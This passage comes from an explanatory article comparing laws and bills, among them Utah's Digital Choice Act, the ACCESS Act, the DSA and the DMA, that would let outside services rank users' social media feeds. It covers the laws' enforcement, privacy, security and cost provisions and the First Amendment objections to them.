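Enforcement may be difficult. A state consumer protection office has to administer the act within its existing budget and can impose fines of up to $2,500 per violation. The act doesn't say whether failing to serve 100,000 users counts as one violation or 100,000, so the maximum fine could be $2,500 or $250 million. A large company could ignore the smaller fine, though a court can also order it to comply.

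### The ACCESS Act

Much of Utah's wording resembles the ACCESS Act, a federal bill that a bipartisan group of senators introduced in 2019 and again in 2022 and 2023. The bill would require platforms with more than 100 million monthly users in the United States to let people move their data and let competing services connect.

Unlike Utah's law, the Senate version would also let a user appoint an outside agent to manage her interactions, content and settings on the platform, on the same terms as if she did it herself. The agent could read and re-rank her feed, and the platform's owner couldn't ban it by contract or block it technically, the way Amazon did with Perplexity's and Meta's agents. The agent would see only what her account can see, so its candidate pool would be as limited as a browser extension's. But it could run on a server, which would make it easier to deliver the results to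 her phone.

In 2021, the House Judiciary Committee approved a version that covered portability and interoperability but left out such agents. Congress has not enacted any version.

| Law or bill | Whom it binds | What an outside ranker gets | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 27 | Platforms, except small firms | Nothing | In force |
| DSA, Article 38 | Platforms with at least 45 million EU users | Nothing | In force |
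| Australia's feed choice | Services the minister names | Nothing in current plans | Passed, rules pending |
| DMA, Article 6(9) | Gatekeepers | The user's own data, with her permission | In force |
| DMA, Article 7 | Gatekeepers' messaging services | Private messages, but no feed | In force, calls due in 2027 |
| Digital Fairness Act | Undecided | Undecided | Not law |
| Utah's Digital Choice Act | Social networks with users in Utah | Posts and reactions of users who agree | In force, new version in July 2027 |
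| ACCESS Act (Senate) | Platforms with over 100 million US users | Access to the user's account as her agent | Not enacted |

### Privacy, security and cost

Platform owners object that a user can't consent on behalf of the friends whose posts fill her feed. Utah requires the friends' consent too, which protects them but leaves outside rankers with few posts. Szymielewicz's proposal for outside apps avoids much of the problem because an app on the user's own device needs to show her only what she could already see. Lawmakers could also require access to public posts without each author's consent, as the DSA does for researchers. That would make many posts available, but it would somewhat reduce the privacy of people who posted publicly without expecting strangers to compile everything they wrote.

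Each new interface also gives attackers another way in. The DMA requires the same level of security across connected messaging services, including end-to-end encryption where the gatekeeper offers it, and lets the gatekeeper take necessary and proportionate precautions. The Senate's ACCESS Act would require agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission. Utah's law is weaker because it requires outsiders to protect the data they receive in line with their own privacy notices and practices, but doesn't set up any vetting. Facebook also had written rules for developers, which didn't prevent the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

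The laws differ on who pays for access. Article 7 of the DMA requires gatekeepers to connect with other services for free. Utah lets companies charge a reasonable fee for use above reasonable limits. The company sets these terms first, and the regulator or a court may review them later. Szymielewicz also favors access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A regulator might base the fee on lost advertising revenue or on the much smaller cost of delivering the posts. If the regulator accepts the owner's usual price, an open interface could be as useless to most outside feeds as X's API is now.

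Small services may also struggle to comply. The DMA and the ACCESS Act apply only to the largest companies, but Utah's act seems to cover a Mastodon server with a single user in the state. Although such a server already uses an open protocol, its volunteers would still have to meet the act's consent and documentation rules.

### Is a feed the owner's speech?

In the United States, the most serious legal objection is that ranking posts is speech, so the First Amendment limits the government's power to interfere with it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that restricted how platforms remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. It also said the government may not interfere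 just to achieve what it considers a better balance of views.

The majority left open whether this protects a feed that responds only to users' behavior, without any standards of its own. Owners who insist that an algorithm just gives people what they want weaken their claim that it expresses the company's views. X's feed predicts users' reactions but also applies rules about spam and violence. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit declined to block California's limits on personalized feeds for children, partly because whether a feed is expressive depends on how each company's algorithm works.

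Supporters of compelled access reply that it doesn't change the platform's own feed. Texas tried to change what Facebook showed people, whereas an access law would let a user who asked read the same posts in another order, knowing that the ranking wasn't Facebook's. Supporters can also cite a 1997 decision in which the Supreme Court upheld, five to four, a rule that made cable companies carry local television stations. The majority accepted that cable companies controlled the route into people's homes, and the rule didn't depend on what the stations said.

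The owners' best counterargument rests on a 1974 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law requiring newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticized. A rule requiring Instagram to show outside feeds in its own app would resemble that law more than a data-sharing rule would. So laws that open the owner's app to outside rankers would help those rankers most, but they probably face the greatest constitutional risk. Utah's act avoids most of this risk because it exempts ranking systems and requires companies only to pass on users' own data.

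Szymielewicz hopes independent rankers would promote social dialogue and quality journalism, which Europeans could encourage with public money or legal preferences. An American law that favored constructive feeds over angry ones would be vulnerable under *Moody*, and much harder to defend than one that let users choose either.

Transparency laws face the free-speech objection as well. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and misinformation, because the court found that it probably forced them to speak on controversial subjects. A duty to list the main ranking signals is more neutral and may be more likely to survive, but an American version of Article 27 would almost certainly be challenged in court.

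Australia's opposition argued that the new law's penalties could encourage platforms to restrict lawful posts, according to GeekRadar. This concern applies far more to the law's broad duty to prevent harm than to the rule giving users a choice of feed, which doesn't require platforms to remove anything.
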